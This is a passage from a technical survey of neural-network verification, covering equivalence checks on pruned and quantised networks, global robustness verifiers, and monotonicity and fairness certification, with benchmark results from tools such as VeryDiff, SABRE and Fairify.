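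3.1y − 3y′ = 3.1·(y − y′) + 0.1·y′.

The first term lies between −0.31 and 0.31 and the second between 0 and 0.2, so f − f′ lies between −0.31 and 0.51. This proves ε-equivalence for ε = 1 in one pass. The true range is 0 to 0.51. With separate ranges, the same proof requires cutting the input interval into nine pieces. If each of five inputs needed nine pieces, there would be 59,049 boxes to check.

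Some single-network verifiers do better than separate ranges by keeping each value as a formula in x until a unit may switch. In this example, one cut at x = 0 would then be enough. In a larger network, however, units switch in many different places. Paulsen and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs and four hidden units, whose weights they round to whole numbers:

| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
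|---|---|
| Separate ranges | −25.76 to 22.93 |
| Formulas on the product network | −21.36 to 19.13 |
| Direct bounds on the difference | −0.53 to 6.81 |

When the bounds are too loose, ReluDiff splits the input region. It chooses which input to split by comparing the two networks' gradients, because an input that affects both networks in the same way contributes little to their difference.

Paulsen and colleagues also compared a network with an exact copy of itself. ReluDiff proved the two equivalent in less than a second. Two single-network verifiers failed on the product network: ReluVal ran out of time after several hours, and DeepPoly could not prove equivalence however long it ran. In total, they tested 842 properties on networks for aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), handwritten digits (MNIST) and human activity recognition. ReluDiff proved 745 of them, often 10 to 100 times faster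 than the other tools, none of which proved more than 413. In each benchmark pair, the networks differed only in that one stored its weights with 32 bits and the other with 16, which favours a method that depends on small differences.

A follow-up from the same group, *NeuroDiff* (2020), keeps formulas for the differences in many places where ReluDiff uses fixed numbers.

### Following both networks piece by piece

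Retraining can change every weight, and a smaller network may have no units that match those of the original. For such cases, Teuber and colleagues developed geometric path enumeration for two networks in 2021 and implemented it in a tool called NNEquiv. The tool sends a set of inputs through the first network and splits the set whenever a unit is on for some inputs and off for others. It then sends each resulting set through the second network, splitting it again if necessary. Both networks are affine on every final set, so linear programming can find their largest difference there.

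The exact version needed 54,390 seconds, about 15 hours, for nine benchmark pairs. Approximating units instead of always splitting reduced this to 2,489 seconds, and further improvements brought it to 1,553. Deciding when to approximate is difficult. Loose bounds make some units appear to switch when they do not, and splitting on these wastes time. With perfect advance knowledge of where to stop splitting, the total would have been 635 seconds.

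Teuber and colleagues made the second networks by retraining ACAS Xu networks or by training "student" networks to imitate an original. They compared NNEquiv with the mixed-integer method, using one processor thread and a limit of three hours per pair:

| Pairs | Inputs | Property | NNEquiv | Mixed-integer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, two retrained networks | 5 | ε = 0.05 | 167 s, 327 s | no answer for either |
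| ACAS Xu, two smaller students | 5 | ε = 0.05 | 85 s, 109 s | no answer, 320 s |
| Digits, one pair | 64 | ε = 15 | 36 s | 20 s |
| Digits, four pairs | 64 | top-1 | 14 s, 95 s, 13 s, 707 s | 4 s, 4 s, 26 s, 386 s |

NNEquiv was faster on all the networks with five inputs, and the mixed-integer program was faster on four of the five with 64 inputs. Teuber and colleagues chose input regions that were hard for the exact version of NNEquiv, so the regions were not a neutral sample. NNEquiv also found many more counterexamples: given two minutes for each of 900 pairs of networks and regions known to contain one, it found 890, while the best version of the mixed-integer program found 315.

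Teuber and colleagues also ran ReluDiff on the ACAS Xu networks that kept their original structure. It quickly proved equivalence when truncation had changed the weights by about 0.00009 on average, but timed out for small ε when retraining had changed them by about 0.48. ReluDiff also cannot compare networks with different structures. NNEquiv can, but it is less reliable when the networks are nearly identical. Corresponding units then switch at nearly the same inputs, so NNEquiv cuts out extremely thin sets, on which linear programming solvers can make numerical errors. They therefore recommend ReluDiff or NeuroDiff for networks with truncated weights.

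### Differential zonotopes

In 2024 Teuber and colleagues returned to bounding the difference between two networks directly, with a tool called VeryDiff. It represents the possible values in a layer by a zonotope, in which each value is a constant plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. VeryDiff computes one zonotope for each network and a third, the differential zonotope, for the difference between them.

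With e standing for x, the weighted sums in the two small networks above are 2.1e and 2e, so their difference is 0.1e. After the ReLU units, VeryDiff represents the difference as 0.05e + 0.05e′, where the new variable e′ covers the approximation error. This expression ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, like the simple bound, but it still depends on the input, so at x = 1 it narrows to between 0 and 0.1. Each unit in a matching pair can be always on, always off or able to switch, and only three of the nine combinations require a new error variable.

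VeryDiff halves the input region when its bounds are inconclusive. Unlike a complete verifier, it is not guaranteed to eventually reach an answer. It can compare layers of different widths by adding zeros for the missing units, so it can also check networks from which pruning has removed whole units.

The main experiments allowed two minutes per query on one processor thread. The ACAS Xu queries used ε = 0.05 and covered 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each, after pruning 5% to 30% of the units. The MNIST queries used ε = 1 and a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, after pruning 5% of the units. Teuber and colleagues ran the general verifiers Marabou and α,β-CROWN on the product network.

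| Tool | ACAS Xu, 306 queries: proved / refuted | MNIST, 701 queries: proved / refuted | Median speed-up of VeryDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 / 153 | 352 / 62 | – |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 / 150 | 175 / 110 | 15 and 517 |
| Marabou | 110 / 109 | 10 / 24 | 141 and 184 |
| NNEquiv | 37 / 142 | 0 / 103 | 37 and 13 |
| Mixed-integer program | 16 / 3 | not run in full | 7,225 on ACAS Xu |

The speed-ups count only queries that both tools solved. Teuber and colleagues warn that the figure of 517 may be exaggerated, because their settings made α,β-CROWN spend 80% of its time refining bounds. α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples on MNIST, probably because it includes methods for attacking networks. NeuroDiff checks only one output, so Teuber and colleagues compared it with VeryDiff separately on that property. NeuroDiff proved 121 of 338 ACAS Xu queries and 410 of 1,089 MNIST queries, while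 VeryDiff proved 169 and 457.

Teuber and colleagues switched off the differential zonotope to measure its effect. The number of proofs fell from 352 to 23 on MNIST, but only from 150 to 149 on ACAS Xu. The likely reason is the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, so splitting can tighten loose bounds. With 784 inputs, the same step gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, so a proof has to succeed after very few splits. The zonotope also helped after heavier changes to the networks. For MNIST networks that lost 21% or 51% of their weights and were then trained further, VeryDiff proved 484 of 3,200 queries with it and 106 without it.

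These measurements give typical running times for particular networks and input regions, but they don't establish the complexity class, which concerns the worst case. If each additional unit doubled the running time of two tools, and one tool was 7,225 times faster, it could handle only about 13 more units in the same time. The number of units is also a poor predictor of difficulty here. VeryDiff settled 99% of the queries on the ACAS Xu networks but only 59% on the MNIST network, which has fewer ReLU units.

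In the experiments, Marabou reported 13 false counterexamples on pairs that all the other tools had proved equivalent. Such errors are easy to catch, as the theory implies, because one can test the reported input on both networks. A wrong answer of "equivalent" is much harder to detect because it comes with no input to test.

### Equivalence where the original network is confident

The differential zonotope did not help with top-1 equivalence. On the pruned MNIST networks, VeryDiff proved 885 of 1,199 top-1 queries with it and 895 without it. If each output can differ by up to 1 between the two networks, the lead of the original network's top class can shrink by up to 2, so this bound cannot rule out a change of class near a decision boundary.

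Teuber and colleagues therefore define δ-Top-1 equivalence, which requires the second network to choose the same class as the original at every input where the original assigns some class a softmax probability of at least δ. For δ = 0.9, the top logit of the original leads every other logit by at least about 2.2 at these inputs. If the networks are ε-equivalent with ε = 1, this lead shrinks by at most 2, so ε-equivalence with ε = 1 is enough to prove 0.9-Top-1 equivalence.

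The definition also makes proofs possible on larger regions. Pruning almost always moves a decision boundary slightly, so ordinary top-1 equivalence is usually false on a region that contains the boundary. The new definition excludes the uncertain inputs near the boundary, so the guarantee depends on the original network's confidence being meaningful.

Checking the property is still coNP-hard. VeryDiff replaces the softmax condition with a condition on the lead, which is exact for two classes. With five classes and δ = 0.9, the lead condition also includes some inputs with confidence as low as 0.69. Proofs remain valid because they cover more inputs than necessary, but some counterexamples may be false.

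The main test used small networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where strict time limits make pruning attractive. The networks had 16 inputs, five classes and two or four hidden layers of 20 to 80 units. Teuber and colleagues pruned 10% to 50% of the units, retrained the networks briefly and allowed ten minutes per query. The input regions extended up to three standard deviations from the average input, not just over a small neighbourhood of one data point.

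VeryDiff proved 77 of 1,600 queries and found counterexamples to 1,427, while α,β-CROWN proved 18. Pruning had reduced the accuracy of some of the networks from about 75% to below 50%. Without differential zonotopes, VeryDiff still proved 73 queries, so most of its lead over α,β-CROWN in the number of proofs came from other parts of the tool. The zonotopes mainly saved time, speeding up verification by a factor of up to 677 for δ = 0.99. The benefit shrank as δ approached 1, because so few inputs remained that the simpler method could handle them.

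A second test on networks that classify rice grains measured how the speedup from differential zonotopes depends on the similarity of the two networks. When the absolute differences between their weights added up to less than 20, the median speedup was more than 100-fold. The speedup declined as the differences grew, and it was smaller with four hidden layers than with two.

### Later work on quantised and pruned networks

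Recent papers try to reuse verification work across the two networks. *MUC-G4* (2025) starts from a finished verification of the original network. For each branch of the search that contains no counterexample, it keeps a small set of conditions that are already contradictory. If the same conditions are contradictory in the compressed network, the verifier can skip that branch. This worked more often after quantisation than after pruning, apparently because quantisation preserves more of the activation pattern. *MUC-G4* acknowledges that its overall performance may be unsatisfactory and attributes this largely to using a conventional linear programming solver.

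A proof about the compressed network can also carry over to the original. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) shows this for local robustness. Suppose pruning changes no output by more than τ = 0.2 in a neighbourhood of a given input, and one output of the pruned network exceeds all others by at least 0.5 throughout that neighbourhood. Then the same output of the original network exceeds all others by at least 0.1, so the original is locally robust. The bound τ must still be proved for the whole neighbourhood, which is an ε-equivalence problem.

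*SimCert* (2026) offers a probabilistic certificate of similar behaviour instead of a guarantee for every input. It notes that differential tools apply to most quantisation methods because these keep the network's architecture, while engineers mostly judge pruning by measured accuracy. VeryDiff's results show that formal proofs are also possible for pruned networks, at least small ones.

Arithmetic is still a problem when checking quantised networks. Teuber and colleagues left them out of their experiments because the available equivalence tools did not soundly handle floating-point rounding.

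### Rewritten computation graphs of large models

The largest networks in the VeryDiff experiments had 3,072 hidden units, while large language models have billions of weights. However, a checker does not need to analyse how a model behaves when a change rearranges the computation but leaves the weights the same. Software that prepares a model for its hardware often makes such changes, for example by dividing a matrix multiplication between two devices.

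Suppose a layer computes ReLU(Au + Bv), where A and B are weight matrices and u and v are parts of the input. One device can compute Au and another Bv, and the software can add the results before applying ReLU. The rules of matrix multiplication make this split correct for all matrices, so the checker can treat A and B as symbols and ignore their billions of values. It can also treat ReLU, or the attention mechanism of a transformer, as an unknown function, because any function gives equal outputs for equal inputs. If the software applied ReLU on each device before adding, the formulas would no longer match. With Au = 2 and Bv = −1, the correct result is 1 and the faulty one is 2.

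This is feasible because every change must follow from a fixed list of algebraic rules. If the software also records which rules it applied, the checker only has to confirm each step, and the work grows with the number of operations instead of the number of activation patterns. Such a checker cannot prove that ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x unless its list contains a rule for this. It does not help with pruning or quantisation, which change the weights. Its proofs also hold only for exact arithmetic, since dividing a sum between devices reorders the additions, which can change the rounding.

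## Experiments with global robustness verifiers

Local and global robustness are both coNP-complete, and the hardness proofs for both use the same network. These results don't determine how much longer the global check takes on a trained network. The gap is hard to measure because global verifiers check different properties, on regions of different widths, and some compute only a bound. The most direct comparison uses the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, on which researchers have run both local and global verifiers.

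### The baseline for a single run

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The latest results are in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems, most of which concern one run of one network, such as whether a small change to a given image can change its predicted class. The networks had between a few hundred and 138 million parameters, and the average time limit per problem ranged from about 20 seconds to 20 minutes. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

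Some of the people who proposed these problems had removed the easy ones, so the problems are not a random sample. A less selective figure comes from the preparation of one benchmark, in which α,β-CROWN checked local robustness for 10,000 test images on each of six image classifiers. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 checks. However, these classifiers had been trained specifically to be certifiably robust.

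The competition includes 186 problems on the ACAS Xu networks. When researchers first attempted them, some runs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186, taking at most 116 seconds on each problem.

The competition has no benchmark named for global robustness. Until 2026, its standard file format could not express relational properties, which involve several runs of a network. A new version of the format can, and two new benchmarks of 50 problems each, "isomorphic" and "monotonic" ACAS Xu, appear to use it for this purpose. Athavale and colleagues note that global robustness still lacks a standard set of test problems.

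### What the wide region and the second run cost

The exact-maximum network from the first section shows where a global verifier loses precision:

N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

If both inputs lie between 0 and 10, only the first unit can switch between on and off, because x₂ is never negative.

In a local check around (5, 3) with ε = 0.1, x₁ − x₂ stays between 1.8 and 2.2, so the first unit is always on and the network is affine in this neighbourhood. Around (5, 5), x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, so the unit can switch. Many verifiers then replace the unit with linear inequalities that allow a value as high as 0.1 when the true value is 0. The unit can switch around only about 4% of the points in the square.

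A global check has to cover the whole square at once. The weighted sum ranges from −10 to 10, and the same kind of inequalities allow the unit a value of up to 5 when its true value is 0. As in the equivalence checks, the two copies of the unit can take different values, here 5 and 0, even if both receive the same input.

Fukuda and colleagues measured how the number of undecided units grows as the two inputs are allowed to differ in more of their coordinates. Their network had 1,034 units, or 2,068 in two copies. When one eighth of the coordinates could differ, an average of 17 units were undecided. When all of them could differ, 406 units were undecided, about a fifth of the total, and the number of problems that their tool solved fell from 41 of 45 to 24.

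A benchmark in the competition shows separately that undecided units make a problem harder. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided units. The property to be proved stays the same but is harder for verifiers to prove.

### Following the difference between the runs

Much of this lost precision comes from bounding the two copies separately. An interleaved twin-network encoding published in 2022 adds a variable for the difference between each unit and its copy, so the verifier can bound this difference directly, as the equivalence checkers do.

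In the example, each input changes by at most 0.1, so the first unit's weighted sum changes by some amount d between −0.2 and 0.2. The resulting change in the unit's value, Δy, lies between 0 and d. This holds everywhere in the square, whether the unit is on or off. Fukuda and colleagues give the linear inequalities that the 2022 encoding uses for this relationship, which here become

(d − 0.2)/2 ≤ Δy ≤ (d + 0.2)/2.

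The table compares the bounds that different methods give for the output change of N on the square:

| Method | Bound on the output change |
|---|---|
| Separate range for each copy | 20 |
| Linear inequalities for each copy | 5.1 |
| Range for the difference | 0.3 |
| Linear inequalities for the difference | 0.2 |
| The same, with separate cases for d ≥ 0 and d ≤ 0 | 0.1 |

The last bound is exact. Let d be the change in x₁ minus the change in x₂. If d ≥ 0, the unit's value rises by at most d, and since the output also contains x₂, the output rises by at most the change in x₁. If d ≤ 0, the unit's value does not rise, so the output rises by at most the change in x₂. The same reasoning limits a fall in the output to 0.1. For δ = 0.15, only the method that gives this bound proves that the network is globally robust.

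Most local verifiers would instead split on whether the unit is on or off. Doing this for the first copy leaves the second copy undecided. In both cases, the output change is bounded between −0.2 and 0.1, which is not enough for a proof. Splitting on the sign of d finishes the proof with two cases.

### What each tool proves

The 2022 encoding computes an upper bound on how much a network's output can change. If the bound is low enough, the network is globally robust. The bound can be too high to prove this even when the network is robust, because the encoding's inequalities also allow changes that the network cannot produce.

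VHAGaR, the 2024 verifier by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, describes both copies by a mixed-integer program and reports a lower and an upper bound on the lead that a class needs for its decision to be safe. With unlimited time the two bounds would meet at the exact value. The remaining tools answer yes or no:

| Tool | Property | If it reports "robust" | If it reports a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
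| Confidence-based verifier (2024) | a confident decision keeps its class | proof | may be false |
| TwoSafe (2026) | the same, or only two confident decisions must agree | proof | real |
| SABRE (2026) | no output changes by more than δ | proof | real |

None of these tools gives a probabilistic guarantee, unlike the earlier method that samples images from a generative model. TwoSafe and SABRE run the network on each suspected counterexample before reporting it. Both can fail to reach an answer, and SABRE can fail even with unlimited time.

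Within three hours, the gap between VHAGaR's two bounds averaged 1.9, compared with 154.7 for an earlier global verifier. If the bounds for some network are 4 and 5.9, then every decision with a lead above 5.9 is safe, some decision with a lead of about 4 is not, and the tool has not determined what happens in between. The gaps are in units of the network's scores, so they depend on the scores' scale and cannot be converted into a success rate.

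### Confidence-based verification

The 2024 confidence-based verifier runs Marabou on two copies of the network side by side. Its developers tested it on networks with up to 15 ReLU units. With five classes, its approximation of softmax can be off by up to 0.40, so it can report a confident change of class between two inputs when the network's actual confidence is low.

TwoSafe, which Athavale and colleagues built on the equivalence checker VeryDiff, uses differential zonotopes. In an equivalence check, both networks receive the same input, so the difference starts at 0. For global robustness, the tool has to represent all pairs of inputs at most ε apart. If the two inputs share all their variables, they are always equal and the tool misses real violations, but if they share none, they can lie at opposite ends of the region, which makes the bounds too loose.

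Athavale and colleagues use one shared variable and two private ones. For an input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the two copies receive

x = 0.5 + 0.45e + 0.05e₁ and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45e + 0.05e₂,

where e, e₁ and e₂ each range from −1 to 1. The difference is 0.05(e₁ − e₂), which never exceeds 0.1. For example, e = −1, e₁ = −1 and e₂ = 1 give the pair 0 and 0.1. A proof checked with the proof assistant Isabelle confirms that this representation covers exactly the permitted pairs.

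The shared variable also keeps splitting from missing pairs. If a verifier cuts the region at 0.5 and treats the halves separately, it never checks the pair 0.49 and 0.51. TwoSafe instead halves the range of e, which gives the overlapping intervals from 0 to 0.55 and from 0.45 to 1. Every permitted pair lies entirely within at least one of them.

Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe with limits of two hours and 32 GB of memory. The networks predict whether law students will pass the bar exam (Law), classify particles at CERN (LHC), advise aircraft (ACAS Xu) and recognise human activities from sensor data (HAR). In the table, κ is the confidence threshold. The last two columns distinguish whether the network must be confident at one of the two inputs or at both for the property to apply.

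| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | ε | κ | Confident at one | Confident at both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 4 | 7 | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved, 1.3 s | proved, 2.0 s |
| LHC | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.7 | no answer | no answer |
| LHC | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | no answer | proved, 58 s |
| LHC | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 2.4 s | proved, 5.4 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | no answer | proved, 6,914 s |
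| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 182 s | proved, 146 s |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved, 1.4 s | proved, 11 s |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | no answer | counterexample, 11 s |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | no answer | proved, 11 s |

The 2024 verifier also proved the Law network robust, in about two seconds. It either timed out or reported counterexamples on the LHC and ACAS Xu networks. Athavale and colleagues inspected the counterexamples that contradicted a proof by TwoSafe and found them to be false. The 2024 verifier ran out of memory on the HAR network.

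In these results, a network's size did not reliably predict how hard it was to verify. TwoSafe proved the HAR network robust for ε = 0.001 over its entire input range without splitting, but for κ = 0.7 it could not determine whether the LHC network, which has less than a sixth as many units, was robust. One likely reason is that the HAR network was the only one of the four trained with L1 regularisation, a penalty on large weights that pushes many of them to 0 and can make verification easier.

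Higher confidence thresholds make proofs easier because they exclude more inputs, but if no input reaches the threshold, the property holds trivially. TwoSafe searches for an input that reaches it and found one for every network except ACAS Xu, so the ACAS Xu proofs may be trivial. The ACAS Xu region also covered only part of the network's domain. On a scale from −1 to 1, two inputs could vary by 1 and the other three by only 0.05 to 0.08.

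Even so, local checks could not easily have replaced this global one. Dividing the ACAS Xu region into cells of width 0.001 gives about 200 billion of them. Checking the neighbourhoods of all these cells, at a millisecond each, would take more than six years. TwoSafe needed 168,798 splits for κ = 0.6 and 2,838 for κ = 0.99.

### Splitting on differences

Global verifiers that only bound the change in the outputs have handled much larger networks than the 2024 confidence-based tool, which handles at most tens of units. Athavale and colleagues give this limit for earlier global verifiers in general, compared with thousands of units for local verifiers. Fukuda and colleagues tested verifiers that bound the output change on networks with 305 to 9,518 units. They first ran RaVeN, an existing tool that bounds the differences in a single pass without splitting. Where RaVeN failed, they ran their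 own tool, SABRE, which splits on the signs of differences as in the example above.

They compared SABRE with two variants that split on the states of individual units. The last column of the table gives the better of the two variants' results.

| Network | Units | Time limit | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by splitting differences | Added by splitting units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 7 min | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
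| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 10 min | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 10 min | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 4,862 | 30 min to 2 h | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 30 min to 2 h | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 of the 817 problems, or 39%. SABRE chooses which difference to split by estimating how much each split would tighten the final bound. This helps, but splitting differences rather than individual units matters more. On ACAS Xu, splitting randomly chosen differences solved 44 additional problems, while splitting carefully chosen individual units solved 12.

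On the CIFAR-10 network, splitting individual units worked better than splitting differences when the two inputs had to be very close together. For ε = 1/256, splitting units solved 16 problems and splitting differences solved 5. For ε = 3/256, splitting units solved 4 and splitting differences solved 8. When ε is small, the differences are already small, so splitting them removes little error. Fukuda and colleagues also found that this network has many more undecided units than the other convolutional networks.

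SABRE can also fail to reach an answer because of those undecided units. Knowing that a weighted sum is larger in the first copy than in the second does not determine whether the unit is on in either copy. Even after SABRE has split every difference, the network may not be affine, which leaves some error. Splitting individual units avoids this because it eventually fixes all their states. A tool could combine both kinds of split, but SABRE splits only differences because it usually reaches the time limit before it runs out of them.

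In the image experiments, Fukuda and colleagues restricted both inputs to a box around one chosen image. For the digits and CIFAR-10, each pixel could differ from that image by at most 12/256, or about 5% of its range. The results show that the tools can compare two runs of a network with thousands of units within such a box, but do not show that they can do so for all images.

### The gap on ACAS Xu

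In the competition, the best tools settled all 186 single-run problems on ACAS Xu within 116 seconds each. RaVeN and SABRE settled 109 of their 230 global problems, or 47%, with a limit of 420 seconds per problem. Fukuda and colleagues took their input regions from the original ACAS Xu benchmark, so wider regions probably explain little of this gap.

A similar gap appears between tools that do not split. A deliberately simple entry in the competition, which searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds, settled 92 of the 186 problems (49%), while RaVeN settled 42 of 230 (18%).

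Neither comparison shows how much harder the second run makes verification. The difficulty of a global problem also depends on the chosen δ, and a value close to the largest possible change makes a proof difficult for any tool. The tools also differ in maturity. Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition, most of them on machines with graphics processors, and developers have been tuning tools for the ACAS Xu problems for years. Applying α,β-CROWN to two copies of each network, with the same regions and several values of δ, would separate the effect of the second run from the differences between the tools.

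## Monotonicity and fairness checks on classifiers trained on real data

The networks in this section predict incomes, loan defaults, repeat offences or exam results from tables of personal data. Most have fewer than 30 inputs and at most a few hundred ReLU units, so a verifier can try to cover the whole input domain instead of a box around one image. Researchers who did this found violations in nearly all the networks trained in the ordinary way.

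### Training until the monotonicity check passes

Penalising outputs that fall as an input rises makes a network more monotone, but does not guarantee monotonicity at inputs that were never sampled during training. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) therefore train a network with such a penalty and then try to prove that it is monotone. If the proof fails, they multiply the penalty's weight by ten and train again.

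At each training step, the penalty adds up the squares of all negative slopes at 1,024 random points in the domain. Liu and colleagues found that this always left the smallest slope slightly below 0, so they added a small constant. (Their printed formula ignores small negative slopes. Penalising slopes below a small positive value would have the intended effect.)

The check tests whether the network's slope in a given input is non-negative on every linear piece, which is exactly when a ReLU network is monotone in that input. With one hidden layer, each unit that is on adds a fixed amount to the slope. For example, a network whose three units add 3, −2 and −2 is monotone if the first unit is on whenever either of the others is, and those two are never on together. A mixed-integer linear program finds the smallest slope that any input can produce, using one binary variable per unit and only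 one copy of the network.

One of the datasets is COMPAS, which records 13 features for each of 6,172 people arrested in Florida. The network predicts whether a person will offend again within two years, and its score must not fall when any of four counts of earlier offences rises. With 100 units in the first layer, verification took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer. Checking the signs of the weights would not have been enough to verify monotonicity in the networks that this method produces. In one of them, 42,972 of 100,000 paths had a negative product of weights.

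In deeper networks, the slope contains a product of switches for each path. Liu and colleagues give every product its own variable, which takes 8,000 variables for three hidden layers of 20 units, and they consider programs of this kind impractical. They instead divide the network into two-layer blocks and train it until every block is monotone, which is sufficient but not necessary for the whole network to be monotone. A different encoding avoids the 8,000 variables by computing the slope layer by layer, because four linear inequalities exactly describe the product of a switch and a bounded number. The same network then needs only 60 switches, although solving the program can still take exponential time.

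The certified network reached an accuracy of 68.8% on COMPAS, compared with 67.3% for a network without negative weights and 68.5% for monotone decision trees. On a dataset of half a million loans, the certified network reached 65.2% and the one without negative weights 65.1%. The comparison includes only models meant to be monotone, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses by being monotone.

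Liu and colleagues also show that plotting one feature at a time can miss monotonicity violations. They trained a COMPAS network with the penalty and varied each of one person's four offence counts separately. The score never moved in the wrong direction, but a combination of lower counts gave the same person a higher score. The plots missed this violation because they cover only four lines through the input space.

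### Correcting predictions instead of the network

In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) correct a network's predictions without changing the network. Suppose a network values otherwise identical houses with 2, 3 and 4 rooms at 200, 250 and 230 thousand dollars. The upper envelope gives each house the highest prediction among those with the same number of rooms or fewer, so the values become 200, 250 and 250. The lower envelope gives each house the lowest prediction among those with the same number of rooms or more, so the values become 200, 230 and 230. Both envelopes are monotone for any network. With several monotone features, the search for the highest or lowest prediction has to cover them jointly, because correcting one feature at a time can leave violations.

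A solver computes the envelope only for the current input, searching over the monotone features and keeping the others fixed. On a dataset of cars and their fuel consumption, this took a few seconds per prediction, whereas finding the worst pair of inputs for a single monotone feature took 48 minutes. Fixing one of the two inputs saved most of that time. However, the solver has to run for every prediction, and its running time grows with the size of the network.

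The experiments also measured how often ordinary networks violate monotonicity. For the car data, up to 50% of the data points had a counterexample, and across all four datasets the share reached 98%. A point counts however slightly the output moves in the wrong direction, so these shares do not measure the size of the violations. Correcting the violations with the envelope had little effect on predictive performance. On US census data, accuracy in predicting incomes was 84% with and without the envelope. On the car data, the mean squared error was 9.33 without it and between 9.19 and 9.63 with it.

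Sivaraman and colleagues also retrained the networks on the counterexamples. This removed 62% of the counterexamples in the test data on average, but only the envelope guarantees monotonicity. Retraining and the envelope together reduced the error on a dataset of Boston house prices from 14.37 to as little as 11.07, so enforcing monotonicity can improve predictions when the true relationship is monotone.

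Monotone structure can also make other properties easier to verify, which is the aim of *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026). In the simplest case, the output never falls when any input rises. Its values on a box of inputs then lie between its values at the lowest and highest corners, so running the network at those two corners gives exact bounds.

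### Fairness checks on 25 trained networks

In *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan (2022) collected 25 networks with 10 to 318 units from the data science platform Kaggle and from earlier papers. The networks predict whether a bank's client will open a deposit, whether a borrower is a good credit risk, or whether a person earns more than $50,000. The main test required that changing only a protected attribute (age, sex or race, depending on the dataset) never change the predicted class. It covered every combination of attribute values within the ranges found in the training data.

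Biswas and Rajan first gave each problem to a general-purpose solver, which settled only one of the 25 within 30 hours per network. Their tool, Fairify, divides the domain into 201 to 16,000 parts, depending on the dataset. Within each part, it deletes the units it can prove are always off, then runs the solver on what remains.

Given 30 minutes per network, Fairify found violations in 19. With an hour and smaller parts, it found violations in three more. The other three remained undecided, and Fairify did not certify any network as fair on its whole domain. Biswas and Rajan call the networks with violations "verified", meaning that the tool reached an answer.

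Networks of similar size trained on the same data differed widely in how many parts contained violations. Of two credit networks with 23 and 24 units, one had violations in 195 of 201 parts, while the other had violations in two and was proved fair on the remaining 199. A part counts as unfair if it contains even one violation, so these counts do not measure the share of people affected.

The number of units was a poor predictor of how hard a network was to verify. After deleting an average of 91% of the units per part, Fairify found one 318-unit network unfair. It left a 40-unit network undecided because it could delete only 11% of the units in the first run.

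If the solver still runs out of time on a part, Fairify also deletes units that were off in 1,000 random tests and seem unlikely to switch on. A proof then applies only to the reduced network, which Biswas and Rajan suggest using instead of the original.

### Training for fairness

In *CertiFair*, Khedr and Shoukry (2022) run a complete verifier on two copies of a network placed side by side. Their networks have two hidden layers of 20 or 30 units. They check every combination of categorical features separately and report the share of combinations with no violation. Their first definition treats two people as similar if they differ only in the protected attribute, and their second also allows small differences in numerical features.

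| Dataset | Who counts as similar | Accuracy: ordinary / fair training | Combinations certified: ordinary / fair training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | only protected attribute differs | 84.6% / 82.3% | 1.8% / 97.9% |
| Census income | numbers may differ slightly | 84.6% / 82.3% | 6.4% / 100% |
| German credit | only protected attribute differs | 75.3% / 72.7% | 14.8% / 92.6% |
| German credit | numbers may differ slightly | 75.3% / 73.0% | 8.6% / 95.1% |
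| COMPAS | only protected attribute differs | 68.3% / 65.1% | 47.2% / 100% |
| COMPAS | numbers may differ slightly | 68.3% / 65.1% | 47.2% / 100% |
| Law school | only protected attribute differs | 87.6% / 84.9% | 34.2% / 70.1% |
| Law school | numbers may differ slightly | 87.6% / 79.9% | 6.9% / 51.9% |

(Every violation of the first definition also violates the second, so the ordinary census network should not do better under the second. The two checks probably used different settings.)

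Under the second definition, a yes-or-no decision cannot depend on a continuous feature that has any tolerance, however small, as earlier sections showed. If the numerical features can take all values in their ranges, the fully certified census network's decisions therefore do not depend on age, working hours or capital gains once the categorical features are fixed. This could also explain why accuracy fell most on the law-school data, where grades and test scores are numerical.

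Fair training adds a penalty based on an upper bound on how much the scores of any two people can differ. Khedr and Shoukry prove that a bound of 0 guarantees fairness. But the bound also covers pairs of dissimilar people, so it can be 0 only if everyone gets the same score. A strong penalty therefore pushes the network towards a constant output. On the credit data, raising the share of certified combinations from 8.6% to 98.8% lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 72.6%, and certifying the remaining 1.2% lowered it to 66.3%.

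They also compared local and global fairness on the census data. In two cases, the verifier found no violation near any data point, but only 66% and 57% of the combinations passed the global check. The local check covers inputs close to real people's data, whereas many of the combinations in the global check may match no real person.

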